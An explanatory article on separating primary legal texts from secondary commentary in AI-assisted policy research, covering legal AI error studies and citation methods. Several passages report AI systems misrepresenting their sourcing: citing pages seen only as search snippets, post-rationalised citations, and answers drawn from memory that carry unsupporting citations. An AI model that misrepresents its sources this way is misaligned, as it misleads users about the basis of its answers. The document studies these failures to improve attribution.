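# Teaching AI research assistants to separate primary sources from secondary reporting in policy analysis

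## Primary and secondary sources for legal and policy facts

People ask AI assistants what a statute requires, whether a regulation is still in force and what a bill would do if it passed. For these questions, the official text is a primary source, and an account of it, such as a news story or a law firm's note to clients, is a secondary source. An assistant can answer from either. The distinction matters for AI because a language model writes equally fluently from both, so a reader who sees only the answer has little evidence of which one the assistant used.

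The difference between primary and secondary sources shows in the question of when the United States rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the regulation on exports of advanced AI chips that the Biden administration published in January 2025.

If asked when the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded, an assistant that had read only Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would answer May 2025. The law firm told its readers on 23 May that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had rescinded the rule the week before. The answer would be November 2026 if the assistant had read the repealing regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), because BIS wrote in its summary that it "formally rescinds" the rule.

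In May 2025, the Department of Commerce issued a press release about the Diffusion Rule whose title began "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission". A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, assessed what that release amounted to in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO that it had "initiated" a rescission, that this was the start of a rulemaking and not a final action, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process ended.

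A reader of the law firm's account can safely conclude that BIS changed course in mid-May 2025 and that the firm believed the rule was gone. That was accurate enough for an exporter wondering whether to expect enforcement that summer, but a compliance officer who removed the rule from the company's list of live regulations did so a year and a half too early. A reader of the official text can rely on the wording of the repeal but needs another source to confirm the date. The copy that BIS put on public inspection leaves the effective date blank, with a note that the rule takes effect on publication and a scheduled publication date of 19 November. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule was published and took effect that day.

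### How an assistant comes by its sources

On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection of documents for the passages that seem closest to the user's question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with citations. Because the search selects passages largely by closeness of topic, it can favour commentary over primary sources. For example, a question about whether BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule closely matches the title of a law firm's note, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, whereas the regulation that rescinded the rule has a title about remote access to semiconductors.

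A deep research agent repeats that loop many times. The model writes a search query, opens some of the results, identifies what information is still missing, and searches again. After reading many pages, it writes a cited report. It can trace a news story back to the bill behind it, which a single round of retrieval often can't do. But it can also cite a page after seeing only the search engine's short extract, and the finished report may not show that it did so.

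An assistant is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be true. If an assistant gave the same high confidence to both "May 2025" and "November 2026" as the date of a single repeal, it would be overconfident about at least one of them.

### Primary for which claim?

Whether a source is primary or secondary depends on the claim it is used to support. A primary source for a claim is the document or record that makes the claim true or directly records it. A secondary source reports, summarises or interprets a primary source. A newspaper article about a bill is a secondary source for the bill's contents, but a primary source for what the newspaper told its readers. The GAO decision is the primary source for what GAO decided. It is a very good secondary source for the claim that the Diffusion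 Rule was still in the Code in May 2026, because the Code itself is the record.

Wikipedia's no original research policy also treats the distinction as relative, so a source may be primary for one statement and secondary for another. For example, a military historian's book on the Second World War is secondary on the war in general but primary where the author describes personal experience of it. Wikipedia's terms don't fully match the ones used here, however. It counts breaking news as primary because the reporter is close to the event, but a reporter's first story about a bill is still a secondhand account of the bill's wording.

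Wikipedia's editors share this starting point, but their rule would seem backwards to a lawyer, because it bases articles mainly on secondary sources. Editors may use a primary source only for plain descriptive statements that any educated person could check against it without specialist knowledge, and any interpretation needs a published secondary source. The rule is meant to keep anonymous volunteers from publishing their own readings of difficult documents. The editors also accept that a document is usually a better source for its own contents than any summary of it. Both parts of the policy suit an AI assistant fairly well. It should take the number of days in a statutory deadline from the statute, but whether the deadline is harsh on small firms is a judgement, for which it should cite someone who has studied the matter.

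The policy bars editors from combining facts from two sources to reach a conclusion that neither source contains. That rule is too strict for an AI research assistant, because legal questions often require this kind of combination, as when a regulation has to be read together with a later amendment. The assistant must be free to combine texts, but it must tell the reader clearly when a conclusion is its own.

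A claim about what an official document contains or does is commentary-only if the assistant making it has read only secondary sources. The claim may well be true, but the reader can't treat it as though somebody had checked the text.

### Binding and persuasive authority

Lawyers sort documents by who issued them. *Law Library Stacks*, an archived web page, defines primary sources as statements of the law from a governmental entity, such as a court, legislature or executive agency. Secondary sources analyse, comment on or restate that law. Librarians at Washington University in St. Louis write that secondary authority "is NOT the law. It is ABOUT the law." Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2018) gives the standard example of a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which is primary, and an article analysing the ruling, which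 is secondary.

Not all primary law binds every court. A court must follow binding authority, which American guides also call mandatory authority, but can choose whether to follow persuasive authority. According to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*, primary law is binding when it comes from the same governing jurisdiction or from a higher court, and is persuasive at most when it comes from anywhere else. Higher courts bind lower ones only within their own state or circuit, according to Chapman University. The Fourth Circuit's reading of a federal statute therefore binds a federal trial judge in Virginia but not one in California. Secondary sources are never binding. Georgetown Law gives the example of the Restatement, a scholarly summary of areas of American law that lawyers may cite in their briefs but that courts treat as only persuasive.

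A text's legal force is whether it binds, persuades or merely informs in a given jurisdiction on a given date. This is easy to confuse with being a primary source, but a bill that died in committee is the primary source for its own wording and has no legal force. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate the legal answers of language models, make the general point that a blog post, a dissent, a district court case, an agency FAQ and a controlling statute "do not warrant the same kind of claim". An answer can cite a real, relevant source and still overstate its legal force.

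Secondary sources are still useful. William & Mary Law School's *Legal Practice Handout* recommends starting with them, especially in an unfamiliar area, because they supply the terminology, help to identify the jurisdiction and cite the primary law. Chapman's librarians say the search should end with primary law that binds the court in question. An assistant may sensibly read in the same order, but it should not stop at the commentary and then write as if it had read the primary law.

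### Official texts, official summaries and reliability

A source's reliability is separate from its kind and its legal force. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* is commentary, like Cassidy Levy Kent's note on the same announcement. It correctly reported that BIS "will rescind" the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it until the official rescission. It differs from the other note in the tense of one verb. Akin Gump's document contains both versions. Its title describes BIS as rescinding the rule, while its text reports an instruction to enforcement officials not to enforce it.

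The loose wording may well have begun with the government, since Commerce had put "Announces Rescission" at the head of its own press release. Official summaries can also leave things out. BIS announced its November 2026 regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that describes one measure, on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. In the summary of the regulation itself the agency lists four:

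- restrictions on chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries
- a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting conditions
- fewer ways for chip fabricators and packagers to overcome the presumptions that apply to their exports of advanced chips
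- the formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule

An assistant that relied on the press release would miss that the Diffusion Rule was gone and that a company shipping chips to Malaysia may now need a licence, even though the release is on a government website, from the right agency and about the right regulation. The release is still the better source for a question about who was behind the rule, because it includes a fact missing from the regulation's summary, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

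### Hard cases

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the news the same day, crediting Politico. Over the following week, other writers gave different accounts of the draft's central test, the level of danger at which the government could have a model blocked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, wrote of more than $1bn in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) gave the figure as at least 50 people and mentioned the alternative of $1bn in damage in the article but not in the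 headline. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, wrote of 50 or more deaths and did not mention injuries. Readers would have to check the draft itself to find out whether a danger to exactly 50 people meets the test and whether injuries count.

The draft is the primary source for its own wording, even though no official body issued it, and Politico's article about it is a secondary source. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) linked to the full text on a file-hosting site and quoted from it, including a provision that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. Four days later, Neely told readers that the full draft had not come out. An assistant that relied on Neely's statement would have stopped looking for a publicly available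 document.

No publisher vouches for a leaked copy, so a file on a hosting site might be one of several versions or might have been altered. The best available evidence about this draft is a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced it with hostile commentary in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as Anthropic's policy ideas put into legislative language, wrote that "a version was shared with the press", and promised to update the wording on when federal law would override state law. His statement confirms who wrote the draft and what kind of document it is, but not that any particular file is accurate word for word. An assistant should keep a provenance record for each claim, containing the supporting passage and the kind and date of the document it comes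 from. For this claim, the record should read something like "draft bill, unofficial copy, authorship confirmed, October 2026 version, no legal force".

An agency's page of frequently asked questions is a primary source for how the agency reads the law and what it tells the public to expect. It is a secondary source for what the statute requires, because it is only an official explanation of the law, and American courts don't ordinarily treat an FAQ as binding. An FAQ stating that small firms are exempt establishes only that the agency holds this position, not that the firms are exempt. An informal document can still have legal effect, however. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of GAO's decision on the May 2025 press release, GAO decided that the planned rescission was not ready for review, but that the directive not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional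 Review Act, the statute that makes agencies submit their rules to Congress.

A consolidated text incorporates all later amendments into the original law, so that nobody has to read them side by side. When a commercial database or a volunteer compiles it, no legislature or agency has adopted the text in that form. Strictly speaking, it is a secondary source, since an editor assembled it from primary sources and could have made mistakes. It may also be the only readable version, as the November 2026 regulation alone amends ten parts of the export rules. The cut-off date matters as much as the editing. A copy of those rules consolidated to 18 November 2026 should still contain the Diffusion Rule, but a copy consolidated to 20 November should not. An assistant can reasonably quote an unofficial consolidation if it records who compiled the text and up to what date. When the answer depends on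 a recent change, it should also open the amending document.

A docket is a court's running list of the filings and orders in a case. Suppose an entry records that a judge has granted a motion to block a state AI law, but the court has not yet released the written opinion. The entry is a primary source for the outcome and the date. It doesn't give the judge's reasons, so an assistant that explains them is going beyond its source. According to the eCampusOntario textbook *Primary, Secondary & Tertiary Sources*, the closest thing in existence to a missing original can count as the primary source. The textbook's example is a scientific article whose readers have nothing more firsthand to consult. This principle applies to the docket entry only until the opinion is available, and only for the facts the entry records.

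A preference for official texts can mislead an assistant about how a law works in practice. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Code contained requirements that BIS was not enforcing. An assistant that had read only the Code could have quoted them accurately and still misled an exporter about what would happen at the border. Akin Gump's note, despite its careless title, was more useful on this point because the lawyers reported that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule. Outsiders seldom see the primary sources for practice, such as enforcement files and licensing decisions. Agencies do describe their own practice, but these are self-reports, as when BIS wrote in November 2026 that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

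Good commentary can also supply a conclusion that an agency has left unstated. A National Law Review writer concluded from the May 2025 announcements that, once the Diffusion Rule was formally repealed, apparently no American export control would restrict the sale of computing power over the cloud, even for AI development in China. Drawing that conclusion required knowledge of the rest of the export regulations. It soon became outdated, because the regulation that finally repealed the Diffusion Rule introduced new restrictions on this kind of remote access.

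## What error studies of legal AI tools have found

Published error rates for legal AI range from about 1 per cent to 88 per cent. The studies test different systems and count different errors. Some count invented citations, some count false claims, and some count answers with at least one fault. All of these are usually called "hallucinations", so two hallucination rates are often not comparable.

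The highest figure comes from an early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose chatbots about US federal court cases. Later papers report its results differently. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives average error rates of 58 to 82 per cent, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives 58 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. One task was to state a case's holding, the point of law the court decided. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson looked up 300 of those answers by hand and could confirm only 42. The models are long out of date, and vendors soon offered retrieval as the solution to such errors.

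### Commercial research tools in 2024

By early 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, were selling assistants that searched their databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that this retrieval step cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024 the team asked three products these questions and, for comparison, GPT-4 without search.

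The researchers scored every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. For example, if a tool states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided that question in 2015, the answer is accurate. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, the statement is still true but the case doesn't support it, and the researchers call the answer misgrounded. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and classed refusals and answers without citations as "incomplete".

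| Product | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, regulations, treatises | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations, editors' notes | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

All three did better than GPT-4, but the range of 17 to 33 per cent makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was. It seldom gave a full answer with citations, and when it did, it was wrong nearly as often as it was right. Of the tools in these studies, it also comes closest to an assistant that reads only commentary, because it has no access to cases or statutes. This limit explains most of the gaps in its answers, but some of its errors did not come from the commentary. In one answer, it described the "undue burden"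 test for abortion laws as current. It cited three articles, one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title, and all three discuss the Supreme Court's reversal of the decision behind the test.

The products that did search primary law often confused which court outranks which, or missed that a later decision had changed the law:

- Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska opinion doesn't even cite the case.
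- It gave the ruling of a small panel of Ninth Circuit judges as the court's position, although the full Ninth Circuit had overruled the panel on that issue.
- Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as good law, and cited in support the case that overruled it.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land, citing the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the ban down.

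Every case in that list is real, so a lawyer who clicked the link would find a genuine document. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Westlaw's tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing any case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations that Westlaw flags as bad law but left the sentences in place. If so, a safety feature was removing the evidence against the claims most likely to be false. A filter for bad citations should remove the accompanying claims too.

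The team also sorted the errors by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and authority that didn't apply to the question contributed to 38 per cent. The main problem with Westlaw was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61 per cent of its hallucinated answers, often when the search had found the correct text.

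None of these rates describes a product on sale today. The tools were changing during testing, and Westlaw's appears to have run on GPT-4. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools failed in ordinary use in 2024.

### Lawyers against AI products

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the testing company Vals AI, added a comparison with human lawyers. A group of law firms supplied 200 US legal research questions with model answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and practising lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the score, citing relevant and valid legal sources ("authoritativeness") 40 per cent, and readability 10 per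 cent.

The AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78 to 81 per cent, ChatGPT 80 and the lawyers 71, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products, but its sources were weaker, averaging 70 per cent for authoritativeness compared with 76 for the legal products. Answers could earn partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong.

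One question, about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, shows why a separate score for sources is useful. The answer key, written in March 2025, listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado's scheme would end on 1 July. ChatGPT's answer in July was more current, correctly giving two states with laws in force. However, it cited only an article on the topic, so the claim was commentary-only.

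One weakness of the marking scheme is that an answer could earn two of the three points for authoritativeness while citing a draft bill, or a law that the legislature had since amended or replaced. A more serious limit is that the questions included instructions on where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI acknowledges that this may have left the products' ability to find sources partly untested. The study can't show whether an assistant would open the statute without being told to.

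The comparison also lacked three large vendors. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, a commentary from the law firm Dentons, adds that most of the questions seem to have been direct, with a single answer. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

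### Invented precedents and invented statutes

Newer models don't always invent fewer cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference, so the true error rates are higher. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and its result is weak evidence about an assistant that opens each case before citing it.

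AI models seem far more likely to get a precedent wrong than a statute. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 AI-written exam answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9 per cent were false, compared with 14.8 per cent of the 2,575 mentions of laws. False mentions included wrong names and reference numbers, and quotations that contradicted the original.

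Those two percentages combine results from three models, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, each of which answered 21 questions with no help, then with sample answers, then with sample answers and the relevant statutes. A third of the prompts therefore included the statutes, but none was designed to supply the precedents, which probably widened the gap. The totals also depend heavily on o3, which produced 539 of the 676 false mentions. The size of the gap may not carry over to current models, but the effect of supplying the text is encouraging. With the statutes added to the sample answers, the share of false mentions fell from 30.8 to 22.8 per cent for o3 and from 17.6 to 5.1 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, though it barely changed for GPT-4o.

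### Errors with the official text at hand

A system that searches only official text still makes mistakes. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on 317 questions, of which 149 were about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 were about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four language models. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that were hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

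| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, search by meaning | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search by meaning | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

The error rate per answer is higher than the rate per claim mostly because each answer contains many claims. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. If each has a 1.5 per cent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 are supported is 0.985^18, or about 76 per cent. Roughly one answer in four would then contain an unsupported claim, close to the one in five that the researchers observed. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same system as 98.5 or 80 per cent reliable. Das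 and colleagues also report stricter rates, which count only contradicted claims. Several of these are higher than the ordinary rates, which is impossible if both use the same evidence, so they are best left aside.

The systems had particular trouble with questions that contain a false premise. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. Many systems answer such questions as if the premise were true. GPT-5 with keyword search made no errors on the benchmark's false-premise questions, but there were only 13. On a new set written by an outside legal expert, it gave faulty answers to 31 per cent of the false-premise questions on the GDPR and 32 per cent of those on the civil code. Magesh and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2024, with the commercial tools most accurate on false-premise questions,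 so the difficulty may depend a good deal on how the question writer hides the mistake.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) includes models from this autumn. Each test item is a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, and the model has to choose the holding for which the court cited it. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 items and offered "none of these" as an option. The six generative models still chose a wrong holding in 38 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86 per cent (GPT-4o-mini, an old model) of those items. All six are small or cheap models that ran with little or no reasoning and no search, so the leading models may well do better. But the situation is familiar in policy research, where it is easy to cite whatever looks closest when the official text isn't among the search results.

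### Court filings and policy reports

In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that relied on ChatGPT. Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones in that matter. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 decisions in December 2025. By 19 October 2026 it had reached 2,203, according to Demir, and in 933 of those matters someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. These totals include only cases that were caught, and they can't be converted into error rates because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

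A single filing often contains both faults. Cronkite News (2025) reported that the judge in an Arizona Social Security appeal found 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". The output of professional tools needs checking too. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Consultants have made the same mistakes in policy work. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by Deloitte of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that doesn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October,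 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee and that a corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, which suggests that the removed references had never supported them.

Official reference works can be unreliable even when AI isn't involved. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested legal tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The answer key came from a compilation that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing. Westlaw's survey tool scored 58 per cent and Lexis+ AI scored 64 per cent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 per cent. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had built, scored 83 per cent. The team then checked 181 cases in which STARA had reported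 a provision and the department had not. STARA was right in 135 of them, which raised its score to 92 per cent.

The team didn't recheck all of the commercial tools' answers in this way, so the tools' scores may be a little low. In a sample of three questions, though, only 5 of the 47 extra provisions that Westlaw's tool reported were real. The department's compilation is an official explanation of state law, and an assistant that treated it as the law itself would have repeated all 135 omissions.

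### Which errors better sourcing could prevent

Invented references are the easiest errors to stop. If the software prints a citation only after the assistant has opened the document, readers will never see made-up precedents or research papers like the ones in Deloitte's report. Checking what later happened to each authority would have caught the overruled California rule and the Missouri ban. Taranukhin and Shwartz class such errors with invented cases, as failures of legal warrant. ChatGPT's answer about hospital forms needed only a label saying that it was based on an article.

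Requiring an assistant to show the passage behind each claim can prevent some errors that come from false premises. For example, the assistant will find no passage in the GDPR that creates a public registry, and it should then say so. Demir's results suggest that a model may offer the closest passage instead, so the check must be strict enough to reject passages that are related to the claim but don't support it.

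Misreading is harder to prevent. In 2024, Westlaw's tool made many of its errors after it had found relevant text, and a preference for primary sources does not prevent such errors. A second model that compares each claim with the passage cited for it might catch some of them, if it interprets the text more accurately than the first.

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a reader can check a misquoted source against the record, but nothing in an answer points to the controlling case it left out. The reader can find the omission only by redoing the research. A provenance record helps a little, because it shows where the assistant looked. STARA searched only statutes in this test, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set through regulations or agency policy. A reader who knew of that limit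 could at least have guessed where to look next.

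## Attaching each claim to a source

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The enacted text gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. An assistant that tells a developer about this deadline can attach a source to the sentence in four main ways.

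### Four ways to cite

The simplest method is to have the model cite sources as it writes. Software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model puts a passage's number after each sentence. If the software rejects any number that isn't on its list, every citation will lead to a real passage. That passage may still not support the sentence, because the model generates the number the same way it generates the words.

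An assistant can also draft an answer first, then split it into claims, search for the passage closest to each claim, and attach that passage as a citation. Some systems then revise the sentence to fit the passage. Every claim gets its own search, and the method works on text from any author. But the closest passage may share the claim's topic without supporting it, and searching for passages that match a draft is a poor way to find its errors.

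A third method is for the assistant to open the document, copy out the words that bear on the question, and write each sentence from them. Slobodkin and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, called "attribute first, then generate". Software can check each quotation against the document and reject any that doesn't match, which would have stopped the invented court quotation in Deloitte's report.

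The assistant can still copy too little, so it needs to collect the definitions and cross-references that a passage depends on. The sentence in SB 53 that sets the 15-day deadline begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A different section defines "frontier developer" in terms of training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An assistant that copied only the 15-day sentence could quote the law perfectly and still mislead a reader about who has to report and how soon.

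In the fourth method, software copies the quotations. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns references that identify the exact characters cited in a source document. A program can then cut those characters from the stored file and show them next to the sentence, so the model can't misquote them. The model still chooses which passage to cite, and the file may be an outdated copy of the statute or a news story about it.

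### Citation recall and precision

The usual standard for a good citation comes from a framework by Rashkin and colleagues called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement meets the standard if it is true on the basis of its sources alone. Gao, Yen and colleagues turned this standard into an automatic test, the ALCE benchmark, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Earlier studies had relied mostly on people to judge citations, which is expensive and hard to reproduce. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. It checks whether the cited passages support each statement by using a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

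The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates measures of attribution, which test whether text can be traced to evidence at all, from measures of citation, which test whether the references are correct and complete. ALCE's two main citation scores are:

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited passages ÷ all statements

Citation precision = citations that count towards a supported statement ÷ all citations

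For recall, the judging model reads all the passages cited for a statement together and checks whether they support it. A statement without a citation scores zero. For precision, a citation scores one if its statement passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the remaining citations do.

Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about SB 53. It cites the statute, a CalMatters news article (2025), and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers submit reports. That page describes the reports but gives neither deadline.

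| Statement | Cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident | Statute, Cal OES page | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death | Cal OES page | No | 0 of 1 |
| The public can't get the reports through records requests | News article | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million | Statute | Yes | 1 of 1 |

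Recall is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and precision is 3/5, or 60 per cent. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 67 per cent.

The third statement earns full marks even though it is commentary-only, because neither score takes the kind of source into account. Someone building a policy assistant therefore needs another measure, such as the share of claims about official documents that cite the document itself. High scores can also come from useless answers. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

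Gao and colleagues used these scores to compare two ways of citing, using a ChatGPT model from March 2023 and questions based on Wikipedia. In the first test, the model wrote from five passages and cited them as it went, and recall was 73.6 per cent and precision 72.5 per cent. In the second, the model answered from memory and software attached the closest passage to each sentence. Correctness was only slightly lower in the second test, at 38.3 compared with 40.4, but recall and precision both fell to 26.7 per cent.

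That comparison puts citing afterwards at a disadvantage, because the model wrote its answer without any documents. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of systems in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They found that adding citations afterwards covered more of the claims, with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favoured precision but was slower. Search quality mattered most in both approaches. A policy assistant could reasonably cite while writing and then run a second search for any claim that still has no source.

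### When the model already knew the answer

A model can write an answer it learned in training and then cite a passage that appears to support it. Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They took statements from a model's cited answers, added them to random documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered documents in 116 of 936 cases (12 per cent).

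Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3 per cent on a set of web questions. Because the added words contain part of the claim, the test is better evidence of how easily a citation moves than of where the model got its answer.

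Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the role of memory more directly. They took answers that contained a value such as a date, replaced that value with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these had citations, a similar rate to the other answers.

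Automatic support checks like ALCE's did no better than chance at picking out the remembered answers. This is surprising, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so the citations couldn't support those answers. A simpler check is to search the cited passage for the date given in the answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this would have flagged all 35 remembered answers, plus about 13 (3.5 per cent) of the other cited answers.

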